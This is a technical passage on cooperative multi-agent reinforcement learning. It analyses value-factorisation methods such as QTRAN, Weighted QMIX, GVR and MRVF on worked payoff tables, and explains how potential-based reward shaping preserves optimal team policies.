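| Sure +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −12, then +10 (total) | −2 | 10 | 8.8 |
| +1, then 0 (total) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are undiscounted, but a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same reversals. A perfect learner would also make these wrong choices, because they are optimal under the changed reward.

Any change that alters the relative spacing of rewards has this problem. For any low, middle and high reward, some gamble between the low and the high one is worth exactly the middle one on average. A change that preserves every comparison between gambles must preserve this tie, so the three new rewards must keep their relative spacing. Only multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant do that for all rewards, and neither makes the joint catch learnable.

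The StarCraft benchmark's original program takes the absolute value of a reward that includes changes in the enemies' health. Tao and colleagues warn that agents could collect extra reward by letting an enemy recover and then damaging it again, so they use the signed reward in their own experiments. Suppose a team removes 50 points of an enemy's shield, waits for the shield to recover and removes it again. The signed changes total $50-50+50=50$, but their absolute values total 150. Clipping the negative change to 0 would give 100.

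Clipping is much safer when the designer applies it to the joint action value instead of the reward. That value is already the expected total of current and future rewards, so the gamble is worth −1 and the sequence −2. Clipping raises both to 0, which is still below the alternatives worth 1. The clipping threshold must be below the best value, or the best joint action will tie with worse ones.

The learner must also use unclipped values in its bootstrapped targets. If every choice in the next state is worth −5 or less, a clipped target would make entering that state appear to carry no penalty. Several methods therefore learn two team values. An unrestricted one estimates the true joint action value from the original reward, and a restricted one supplies the scores that the agents act on.

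### QTRAN: a sum that may overestimate

QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, lets the restricted value be wrong in a harmless direction. Let $Q_{jt}$ be the unrestricted value and $\bar{\mathbf u}$ the joint action formed by the agents' highest-scoring actions. If every agent sees the full state, the method requires

$$\sum_i Q_i(u_i)\;\begin{cases}=Q_{jt}(\mathbf u) & \text{if } \mathbf u=\bar{\mathbf u},\\ \ge Q_{jt}(\mathbf u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

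The sum must be exact for the agents' own choice and may overestimate everything else. These requirements are enough to make that choice the best one, because for any joint action $\mathbf u$

$$Q_{jt}(\mathbf u)\le\sum_i Q_i(u_i)\le\sum_i Q_i(\bar u_i)=Q_{jt}(\bar{\mathbf u}).$$

When agents see only part of the state, QTRAN adds a correction that depends on their histories but not on their actions. Training penalises any mismatch at $\bar{\mathbf u}$, but for other joint actions it penalises only sums that are too low. On the two-hunter game, the sum for the joint catch was 8.00, the correct value. The sums for lone attacks ranged from 1.9 to 6.1, well above the true reward of −12, but these errors do no harm because both hunters still score Catch highest.

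The guarantee applies to a learner that meets the requirements exactly, but the penalties only push training towards them. Son and colleagues also found the inequality too loose in practice, because a poor joint action could have a sum close to that of the best one. Their stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, requires the sum to be exact for at least one of each agent's actions, given what the other agents do.

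The difference mattered in a predator-prey task where a joint catch by two or more predators earned a reward of 1 and a lone catch brought a penalty of up to 1.5. With four predators and the highest penalty, the basic version never reached a positive reward, while QTRAN-alt was still improving after 10 million steps. VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

Son and colleagues also argue that their requirements are necessary for IGM once the scores are suitably rescaled. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the proof shows only that some suitable rescaling exists. The inequality above relies only on the requirements being sufficient for IGM, so the objection doesn't affect it.

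### Weighted QMIX: caring less about poor joint actions

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps QMIX's monotonic mixture but changes how much each error counts. If only the error on the best joint action counted, QMIX could fit that action's value perfectly, but nothing would keep the other estimates below it. The idealised version therefore gives the best joint action weight 1 and all others a small weight $\alpha$. The optimistic version gives weight 1 to every joint action whose value the mixture currently underestimates, and $\alpha$ to the rest.

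On the hunters' table, setting $\alpha=0.1$ reduces the error of the fit that ranks Catch first from 288 to 28.8. The best fit that ranks Catch last now has an error of 115.9, so the right ranking has a much larger advantage than it had with equal weights.

Rashid and colleagues use this table to argue that even an ideal QMIX, one that always finds the closest monotonic fit, picks the wrong joint action for the hunters. Their solution for it has −12 for every joint action that involves Catch. That table has a squared error of 400, and another monotonic table has 288, so theirs can't be the closest fit. QMIX does fail on this game in training, but their example doesn't show that an ideal QMIX would, although games with other payoffs do show that an ideal QMIX can fail.

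The paper proves that, for both versions, some positive $\alpha$ makes the weighted fit peak at the best joint action. Yet Tao and colleagues give a table where the agents don't settle on the best joint action for any $\alpha$. A game with two actions each shows how this can happen:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 3 | 3 |

If Agent 1 ranks a first, QMIX must assign (a, B) a value at least as high as that of (b, B). Their rewards are 0 and 3, so both get a value of 1.5, and the weighted error is $4.5\alpha$. If Agent 1 ranks b first, QMIX must assign (b, A) a value at least as high as that of (a, A). Their rewards are 3 and 4, and the weighted error is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is smaller for every positive $\alpha$. Agent 1 therefore chooses b and the team gets 3. The joint action (a, A), worth 4, ties with (b, A) for the highest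 team value, but the agents act on their own scores.

The theory also assumes that every agent sees the full state, and Baisero and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to teams with private observations.

In practice, finding the best joint action to give it weight 1 would take too long. The "central" version instead gives weight 1 to the agents' current choice and to any stored step whose target exceeds that choice's value. The optimistic version compares each stored target with the mixture's own value. Both compare individual targets, which still contain luck. In the gamble, +10 counts fully under the optimistic version and −12 only with weight $\alpha$. The fitted value is then

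$$x=\frac{10-12\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which is 8 for $\alpha=0.1$ instead of −1. The gamble beats the sure +1 whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.69, so the weighting brings back the failure of clipped rewards even though the reward is unchanged.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), warn that highly optimistic learning is vulnerable to chance in this way. Their method gives each agent an optimistic helper, which learns fully from better-than-expected results and only partly from worse-than-expected ones. The helpers suggest promising joint actions, which the main learner then weights more heavily. A helper that learns from sampled rewards would overvalue the gamble by the same formula.

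Both practical versions of Weighted QMIX nevertheless solved a predator-prey task with eight predators and a penalty of 2 for a lone capture attempt. They solved it faster than QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. On several StarCraft maps, Weighted QMIX also performed better than QMIX under long periods of random exploration. On the corridor map, however, only QMIX with extended exploration won any battles. Changing the architecture of the unrestricted network improved Weighted QMIX considerably on that map, so the method's performance doesn't depend on the weights alone.

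### Greedy-based Value Representation: hiding how bad the bad outcomes are

Wan and colleagues' Greedy-based Value Representation (GVR) goes further by changing the target values themselves. Joint actions worse than the agents' current choice all get the same target, a little below that choice's value. Better joint actions keep their true values.

Suppose the joint catch is worth 8, one safe joint action 6, and a lone attack −12. If the agents currently favour the safe action and value it at 5.8, a gap of 10% raises the target for every worse outcome to 5.22, while the target for the joint catch stays at 8. The agents no longer learn how bad a lone attack is, but to choose well they only need to know that it is worse than their current choice.

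This keeps the agents on the best joint action once they favour it. To make them leave a worse one, the better joint action must also occur often enough in the data. If all $n$ agents have to change their action and each has $m$ actions, Wan and colleagues derive the condition

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon/m}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m}\right)^{n-1}>\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+e},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the gap in the targets and $e$ the relative margin by which the better joint action wins. With a gap of 10%, a margin of 30% and three actions each, two agents need $\varepsilon$ above 0.5 and four agents need it above 0.837. Almost random play is impractical in long episodes, since the team would rarely get far enough to learn the later steps.

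GVR therefore stores episodes that contain better joint actions in a separate memory and replays them with extra weight. This keeps their share of the training data from shrinking as the team grows. GVR guarantees that training can settle only on the best joint action, provided exploration finds the better joint actions and the learner recognises them.

The practical version counts an episode's return as better than expected only if it exceeds the average estimate of several value networks by three standard deviations. This guards against differences between the networks' estimates, but not against luck in the environment. If every network estimates the sure reward at 1, and a gamble is equally likely to pay +10 or −12, then +10 counts as better and is used as the target, while −12 counts as worse and gets a target of 0.9. The gamble's targets average 5.45, even before the extra weight is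 applied.

In one-step games with up to four agents and twelve actions each, GVR was the only method whose median run found the best joint action at every size. It also solved predator-prey under all three penalties tested, while Weighted QMIX with $\alpha=0.1$ solved only the version with a penalty of 2. On some difficult StarCraft maps, GVR worked better without the three-standard-deviation rule.

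### Where training can settle

These methods share the difficulty that the quantity they minimise depends on the joint action the agents currently favour, which changes during training. In April 2026, Tao and colleagues introduced the idea of a stable point to describe where training can end. To test whether the currently favoured joint action is a stable point, one holds it fixed wherever it affects the data, the weights or the targets, and finds the best fit. It is a stable point if the agents' highest-scoring actions under that fit still form the same joint action. It is strongly stable if this holds for every best fit, and weakly stable if it holds for only some.

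A method can guarantee that agents learn the best joint action only if that joint action is strongly stable and no other joint action is stable. Weighted QMIX does not meet this condition because the best joint action may not be stable, as in the game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3.

QPLEX can get stuck. It can represent any table whose peak is the joint action the agents favour, using the form

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf u)=\sum_i\max_{v}Q_i(v)+\sum_i\lambda_i(\mathbf u)\Big(Q_i(u_i)-\max_{v}Q_i(v)\Big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

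Suppose both hunters favour Left and the data contain all nine joint actions equally often. QPLEX can fit seven of them exactly, but it can't value the joint catch above (Left, Left). Its best fit values both at 4, midway between their payoffs of 8 and 0. The weights $\lambda_i$ for the joint catch fall to zero, so its error no longer changes the hunters' scores for Catch. The errors on the two joint actions cancel in the shared maximum, and training stops with both hunters staying away. Tao and colleagues found similar traps in other tables, including one that QMIX solves easily.

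ResQ, a method from 2022, has the opposite weakness. It adds a correction that is never positive to a monotonic mixture and switches the correction off for the currently favoured joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that only the best joint action is stable under ResQ, but only weakly. Training can therefore drift away from that action after finding it. In their example, the agents have found the joint action worth 8. The mixture can value it at 8 and another joint action at 9, while a correction of −9 brings the other to its true value of 0. Every team value is then exact and the loss is zero, but the agents' own scores favour the joint action worth 0.

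### Clipping in rounds

Tao and colleagues argue that no single fit is likely to make the best joint action the only stable point, so their method, Multi-Round Value Factorization (MRVF), improves the choice in steps. It learns an unrestricted joint value $\hat Q_{jt}$ from the original reward and lets the agents choose several times before they act. In round one, a monotonic mixture fits $\hat Q_{jt}$ directly. In round $k$, its target is the gain over the joint action chosen in the round before, $\bar{\mathbf u}^{k-1}$, with any loss clipped to 0:

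$$\max\big\{\hat Q_{jt}(\mathbf u)-\hat Q_{jt}(\bar{\mathbf u}^{k-1}),\,0\big\}.$$

Their worked example extends the two-hunter table with two rewards for safer joint actions:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | −12 | 0 | 5 |

An ideal QMIX gets this table wrong under random play. Its closest fit has a mean squared error of 36.2 and peaks at (c, c), while the best fit that peaks at (a, a) has an error of 45.6. The agents therefore choose (c, c) in round one, which is worth 5. In round two, the target for (a, a) is $8-5=3$ and all the others are 0. A monotonic mixture can represent that table exactly, so the agents choose (a, a), which is worth 8. In round three every target is 0, so the choice would be arbitrary. MRVF avoids this by comparing $\hat Q_{jt}$ for the old and new choices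 and keeping the old one unless the new one is better.

MRVF's clipping removes the −12s that made (a, a) hard to learn, but $\hat Q_{jt}$, the team's estimate of future rewards, still learns from the original rewards and never from the clipped targets. If $\hat Q_{jt}$ is accurate, MRVF chooses correctly in both the gamble and the two-step sequence. It also works for tables of negative payoffs, because it clips at the value of the previous choice instead of at 0.

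### What the theorems establish

The guarantee depends on a condition called strict improvement, under which every round finds a better joint action until the team reaches the best one. Because the number of joint actions is finite, the team must eventually reach it. A second theorem, that a joint action with the lowest target can't be a stable point, is meant to show that MRVF meets this condition. Clipping gives the lowest target to every joint action that is no better than the previous choice, so training can settle only on an improvement.

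The theorem assumes an ideal QMIX, a sufficiently small exploration rate, and centralised exploration, in which a single random draw picks a whole joint action instead of each agent drawing separately. Applying the result to a real task also requires $\hat Q_{jt}$ to rank joint actions correctly.

Even under these assumptions, there is a gap in the argument. The theorem shows that training can't settle on a joint action that brings no improvement, but it doesn't show that training settles at all. Suppose two agents should work on different tasks:

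| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the agents chose (A, A) in the previous round and currently prefer it in this one. Clipping changes nothing, because no value is below 0. With little exploration, nearly all the data come from (A, A), so the fitted value there must be about 0, while the other three joint actions count equally in the fit. If (A, B) has the highest fitted value, the fitted value of (B, A) can't be above that of (A, A), which gives a squared error of 81. If both agents rank B first, the other three joint actions can share a value of 6.33, for a total squared error of 60.7. This is the best fit, so the agents switch to (B, B), which is also worth 0. By the same calculation, they then switch back to (A, A).

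An ideal learner would therefore cycle between the two worst joint actions without contradicting the theorem. MRVF's final comparison would stop the team from accepting a worse choice, but it wouldn't find the payoff of 10. Real networks change gradually, so they may escape such a cycle. The theorem doesn't establish strict improvement, so experiments should test for it.

### The experiments with MRVF

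Tao and colleagues used three rounds in all their experiments. They first tested the methods on randomly generated one-step games, which they call risk-reward games. The team earns a positive reward only when all agents choose actions that form one of a few matching combinations, and the reward is negative if even one agent deviates. With three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions have positive rewards. MRVF found the best joint action in all five games, while QTRAN and Weighted QMIX earned moderate rewards and QMIX earned only the smallest positive rewards.

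With five agents, MRVF still usually found the best joint action, while the other methods rarely earned a positive reward. When each of the five agents had eight actions, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions gave a positive reward, and MRVF fell short of the best reward, though it did better than the other methods. Rare rewards remain a problem because MRVF has to learn a joint action's unrestricted value before clipping can single that action out.

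The predator-prey task had eight predators and eight prey. Two predators that captured a prey together earned the team a reward of 10, and the penalty for a lone attempt was set to 0, 2 or 5. With no penalty, all the methods did well. With a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX performed adequately and ResQ's results fluctuated widely. With a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid captures and earned about 0, while MRVF still captured prey.

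The result at a penalty of 5 is more convincing, because QMIX's failure at 2 depended on the exploration schedule. In the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ fell to its final value within 50,000 steps. When Tao and colleagues stretched this to a million steps, or kept exploration fully random, QMIX also learned to capture at a penalty of 2, but it still failed at 5. The two-agent formula gives a limit of 2.5 for random play with six actions, which is between these two penalties. However, the formula's limit was far too high in the task where three predators must cooperate, so its agreement with these results may be partly luck.

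Two ablations help to explain MRVF's success. One used a single round, and the other used several rounds but fitted the unclipped value in each. Both did worse than the full method in the risk-reward games and under large predator-prey penalties. Agents in the unclipped version also learn what the team chose in the previous round, so clipping must add something beyond that information. As the penalty rose, the share of decisions that came from the second round grew from 30% to nearly 50%. The third round supplied only about 5%.

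On StarCraft, MRVF was among the best methods in six scenarios and the worst in none, while QMIX was among the best in three. MRVF's advantage was clearest on three maps, but its difference from QMIX was small on the very hard map 6h_vs_8z and on the newer SMACv2 benchmark, where win rates were about equal. The single-round version of MRVF did nearly as well as the full method.

These small differences make sense given StarCraft's reward. On one map, a perfect battle earns 1,000 points before scaling, of which 750 come from damage. One agent's action at one step changes only a small part of this total, so StarCraft rarely has the steep drops in reward around the best joint action that cause problems for the hunters. Tao and colleagues attribute MRVF's gain in StarCraft mainly to the extra information about teammates' intentions.

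Comparisons with Weighted QMIX on these maps also depend on implementation. On one map, Tao and colleagues gave Weighted QMIX their own joint-value network and centralised exploration. Its poor results turned out to stem partly from its original network and exploration method, so they don't measure the effect of the weighting alone.

### Do the agents still act alone?

After training, VDN and QMIX agents need only their own histories, but MRVF agents must also know what their teammates intended to do, because each round after the first gives every agent the joint action from the previous round. The stopping rule also requires evaluating $\hat Q_{jt}$, which takes all the agents' histories as input and, on most of the StarCraft maps, the true state. In the published procedure, this rule can end the rounds early at test time, but training always runs all of them.

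Tao and colleagues acknowledge that MRVF can be viewed as several rounds of communication. This makes the comparison with QMIX uneven in tasks with private observations, because MRVF's agents have information at test time that QMIX's agents lack. On StarCraft, MRVF learned faster than CommFormer, a method designed for communication, and usually finished with a higher win rate. MRVF needs more computation than QMIX to run, since it may evaluate the agents' scores and the joint value up to three times per step.

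The objection doesn't apply to the one-step games, because nothing is hidden in them. Each agent could store a copy of all the networks, work through the rounds by itself and reach the same joint action as its teammates. Two hunters who can each see the whole field could do the same. If each sees only part of it, they need a channel fast enough to exchange intended actions before every move, and something with access to both their histories has to decide when to stop.

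## Does potential-based shaping recover the intended team behaviour?

MRVF keeps the designer's reward but requires agents to exchange their intended actions. Potential-based shaping instead adds a bonus to the reward without changing the learner, and the bonus takes a form that can't change which joint policy is best. The bonus can bring two hunters to the animal sooner. But once they are next to it, the bonus shifts the values of all nine joint actions equally, so an ideal VDN or QMIX learner that would have stayed away without the bonus still stays away.

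### A bonus that cancels out

Bonuses for partial progress are risky because an agent may collect them again and again. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a bonus that circling can't exploit. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then adds

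$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Suppose the potential is 5 beside the animal and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma=0.9$. Walking up to the animal earns $0.9\times 5=4.5$. Walking away again costs 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the round trip earns nothing.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

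The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign, when the team arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. It also disappears in a task that never ends, provided that the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Every joint policy $\pi$ then has the return

$$J_\Phi(\pi)=J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

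The shaping terms add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state. The team has no influence on that state, so the ranking of joint policies stays the same. This holds however the agents choose their actions, so it also covers teams in which each agent sees only part of the state. The agents don't need to know the potential, because the training program can compute it from the true state, and it isn't needed after training.

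### Which reward changes are safe in every environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant and adding a potential-based bonus preserve the optimal policies in every environment, but any other change to the reward alters them in some environments, unless the designer assumes more about the task. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that potential-based bonuses remain the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies even for a much smaller set of environments, where the designer already knows that certain transitions can't happen.

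Adding a constant $b$ to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. A potential of $-b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state produces a bonus of exactly $b$ per step. With $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the potential is −10 and the bonus is $-9+10=1$. If the episode ends and the potential there is zero, the bonus on the last step is 10 instead of 1, which equals the discounted total of a bonus of 1 per step that continued for ever. This larger final bonus removes the incentive to prolong the episode that a plain bonus per step creates.

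A designer who knows exactly how the environment works has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one known environment. There must be a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for each action, the expected new reward plus the discounted $\Psi$ of the next state equals $\Psi(s)$ if the action was optimal before and is lower if it wasn't. In a one-step game, the best entries of the table need only stay the best. Clipping the hunters' −12 to 0 meets this condition, although the same clipping changes which choice is best in a game with a gamble. Skalse and colleagues also allow the designer to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, the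 designer could replace a gamble between +10 and −12 at even odds with a sure −1, but only if they knew the odds.

### From optimal policies to equilibria

When agents have separate rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so multi-agent theorems concern Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the cancelling sum to each agent in turn. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus changes the return of every policy available to an agent by the same amount, so the agent's best response stays the same. The equilibria therefore also stay the same, however many agents receive a bonus.

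*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves this sufficiency result by a different method and adds a necessity result. If an agent's bonus isn't potential-based, some game exists in which it changes the equilibrium. The paper's counterexample has three states. Agent 1 can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Suppose the bonuses total 4 more on the detour than on the direct route, while the original reward is 2 higher for going directly. Agent 1 should go directly, but the bonuses make the detour better by 2. Potential-based bonuses can't do this because they have the same total on both routes. The paper allows each agent its own reward, but giving every agent Agent 1's reward turns the example into a team game, so the necessity result applies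 to teams too.

When the agents share one team reward, the cancelling sum gives a stronger result than either theorem because it shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all joint policies, including which is best. Shaping therefore preserves the goal of every cooperative task, as long as the designer handles discounting and episode endings correctly.

### The bad equilibria survive as well

The four joint actions in which neither hunter attacks are equilibria of the two-hunter game, and they remain equilibria after shaping. The game ends after one step, and the potential at the end is zero, so the bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for all nine joint actions. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every entry in the payoff table, which does not change what VDN or QMIX selects.

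The extra equilibria wouldn't be a problem for a central controller, which could pick the largest entry in the table, but separate agents can't rely on this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a similar point about games with several equally good joint actions. Treating such a game as a single decision over joint actions preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of those joint actions each agent will select.

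In longer games, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents that learned independently. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe option that pays 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents choose an action, and the team gets 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. There are three kinds of equilibrium: taking the safe option, matching on one action and matching on the other. Each version of the experiment had 100 runs of 100,000 episodes:

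| Added reward | Start | Risky state | After a match | After a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | Agents match in 72% of episodes |
| Helpful potential | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | Agents match in 100% |
| Misleading potential | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 | Agents take the safe option |
| Plain bonus on arrival | 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 | Agents mismatch |

The misleading potential made the mismatch attractive at first, and Agent 1 presumably learned from the resulting losses to avoid the risky state. The agents settled on the safe option after about 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without shaping needed 29,000 to settle. They never settled on the mismatch, because it isn't an equilibrium and no potential can make it one. The plain bonus could make it one. Excluding the 5 that every policy receives for the start, a mismatch earned $10+30-10=30$ with the bonus, a match earned 20 and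 the safe option earned 9, so the agents that learned to mismatch had found the best policy under their reward.

The differences in original reward are small. Unshaped runs averaged about 9.7 per episode if those that didn't match took the safe option, compared with 10 for the helpful potential and 9 for the misleading one. The helpful potential also marked the right outcome directly, so the designer already had to know what the agents should do. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko tested less direct advice on KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011). Their potentials encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or to take on particular roles, and the players learned faster with shaping.

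### What VDN and QMIX do with the bonus

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a single agent that stores its values in a table behaves the same whether it receives the shaping bonus or instead starts with its values higher by $\Phi(s)$. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents, each with its own table. The same reasoning works for VDN and QMIX, though the derivation below doesn't come from either paper.

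Assume that the potential depends only on the state, stays fixed and is zero at the end of an episode, and that shaping and learning use the same discount. Assume also that every agent sees the state, that the learner finds the best fit at every update, and that exploration depends only on differences between scores, as epsilon-greedy exploration does. Now compare two learners with the same data. One receives the original reward and currently has the team value $Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf u)$. The other receives the shaped reward and has $Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf u)-\Phi(s)$. For the same stored step, the shaped learner's target is

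$$y_\Phi=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{\mathbf u'}\big(Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf u')-\Phi(s')\big)=y-\Phi(s).$$

The potential of the next state cancels, so every target for state $s$ is lower by $\Phi(s)$, whichever joint action the team took. VDN can match this by subtracting $\Phi(s)/n$ from every score of each of its $n$ agents, and QMIX can match it by lowering the final bias of its mixing network by $\Phi(s)$. The errors stay the same, so the new best fit is the old one minus $\Phi(s)$, and the two learners' values still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$ after the update. With the same random draws, the learners take the same joint actions and collect the same data, so the same reasoning applies to every later update.

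Setting the potential to 5 in the hunters' state lowers VDN's estimate for the joint catch from −6.22 to −11.22 and its estimate for staying away from −3.56 to −8.56. Both fall by 5, so the hunters still stay away. The squared errors of QMIX's two competing fits don't change either. No potential on states removes the reason these methods misestimate the joint catch.

When agents have private observations, QMIX can still lower its bias by $\Phi(s)$ because its mixing network receives the true state. VDN has only the agents' histories, and a sum of separate functions of those histories may be unable to match the potential. Shaping still favours no action if the data come from one fixed policy per agent and each score can be any function of the agent's history and current action. Given an agent's history, its random choice of action carries no information about the state, so making the estimate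 of the potential depend on that choice would only add error. The part of the potential that VDN can't represent also averages out in the targets for earlier steps. A replay memory can break the fixed-policy condition because it mixes play from different stages of training. An agent's action may then indicate which stage a step came from, and therefore what its partners were probably doing.

### Where a benefit can come from

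Ordinary learners start with more or less arbitrary values and don't subtract the potential from them. The benefit of shaping comes from this difference in starting values, which affects exploration. Steps towards states with a high potential look good until the learner discovers that it will later lose the potential it gained. Wiewiora points out that when an agent has to find a goal and its values start too low, the number of steps it takes to get there for the first time may grow exponentially with the size of the task. The number grows only polynomially if the values start too high and the environment is deterministic. Two hunters who begin far apart on a large grid could benefit in the same way from a potential that rises as they approach the animal.

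Shaping could even hide the miscoordination penalty for a while. Suppose a hunter who attacks alone spends one more step injured before the episode ends, the injured state has a potential of 12, all other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. A lone attack then earns $-12+12=0$, and the shaping term subtracts 12 on the next step. If the learner initially values the injured state at 0, it starts out learning from the same payoffs as in the game without the penalty, where VDN prefers Catch.

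This help is temporary because the learner's value for the injured state falls as the hunters fail. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops below −8 after 11 visits. Hunters who act at random reach that point in about 25 rounds, and VDN's fit to random play then ranks Catch below the alternatives again. The hunters keep attacking only if they are already doing so more than three times in eight by then. CURO also removes the penalty temporarily, but its designer decides how long the easier stage lasts, whereas in shaping that depends on how quickly the team learns from its failures.

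Even a perfect potential leaves VDN's errors in place. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential, and Lu and colleagues showed that the shaped immediate reward is then enough to rank the actions. In the earlier example, the team chooses between a sure 7 and a small game worth 8, which VDN values at 6.5. The perfect potential is 8 both before the choice and inside the game. Entering the game earns a shaped reward of 0, but VDN now values the game at $6.5-8=-1.5$. Taking the sure amount earns $7-8=-1$, so the team still takes it.

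A learner that compared only the immediate shaped rewards, 0 and −1, would choose correctly. But a designer who already knew the optimal value of every state would have little need for learning, and if the potential is imperfect, ignoring future rewards can change the learner's goal.

With neural networks, shaping could also help by making optimisation easier. A potential close to the optimal values makes the training targets smaller, and deep learners are sensitive to the size of their targets. A better choice of reward scale might therefore produce the same gain. An experiment would have to compare shaping with changes to the reward scale, the starting values and the amount of exploration to separate these explanations.

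### Potentials that depend on actions

Since a potential on states can't favour one joint action over another, a designer might attach it to actions as well. Wiewiora and two colleagues proposed this for single agents in 2003, with the bonus

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',\mathbf u')-\Phi(s,\mathbf u),$$

written here for a joint action. The bonuses still cancel in the sum, but they now leave behind the potential of the current action. The shaped value is $Q(s,\mathbf u)-\Phi(s,\mathbf u)$, which can rank the joint actions differently from $Q$. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the learner must therefore add the potential back when it chooses an action.

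Without this correction, the advice has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a designer tries to encourage the joint catch by giving it a potential of 20 and everything else a potential of 0. The game ends after one step, so the shaped reward for the joint catch is $8-20=-12$, and the hunters now have even less reason to attack.

With the correction, the advice can help. Under random play, VDN's fit plus the potential gives 2.67 for the joint catch and −1.33 for staying away, so the team attacks. By the same calculation, any potential above 8 on the joint catch is enough. But bad advice can also change the team's choice. A potential above 4 on (Catch, Left) makes the team choose that lone attack, despite the penalty of 12. A learner that could fit the whole table would learn $Q-\Phi$ exactly, so adding $\Phi$ back would cancel the advice. VDN can't fit a potential that belongs to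 one particular combination of actions, so part of the advice permanently affects its choices, and the guarantee that the advice can't change the final policy no longer holds.

The correction also prevents decentralised execution. Finding the joint action with the largest sum of team value and potential requires every agent's scores and a comparison of all joint actions, which is impractical for large teams. The agents could avoid this search if the potential were a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action, because each agent could add its own term to its scores. But VDN would have subtracted the same terms during training, so with an ideal fit, adding them back would rank the actions as they would be ranked without shaping. With QMIX, adding each agent's term to its own scores may not give the largest sum, because the mixing network may weight an agent's score differently depending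 on the other agents' scores.

A later method was meant to turn any advice into a potential on actions by learning the potential during training. According to Forbes and colleagues, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found that the method's guarantee covers only the first action of an episode, so later actions may be wrong under the original reward. The paper's replacement method shrinks the bonus to zero during training. This protects the goal because training ends on the original reward, as it does in a curriculum that restores the full penalty.

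### Matching discounts and episode endings

The bonuses cancel only if shaping and learning use the same discount. If the bonus is $\gamma_F\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ and the learner discounts by $\gamma$, the sum over an endless task is

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma_F-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The second term rewards the team for spending time in states with a high potential. If the potential beside the animal is 10, with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma_F=1$, the team receives a shaping reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for each step it waits, so waiting forever gives a return of 10. If the team catches the animal on the next step, it receives 8 for the catch but loses 10 through shaping, which reduces the return to $10+0.95(8-10)=8.1$. With matching discounts ($\gamma_F=\gamma$), each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.5, and over an infinite wait the discounted penalties cancel the reward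 for arriving.

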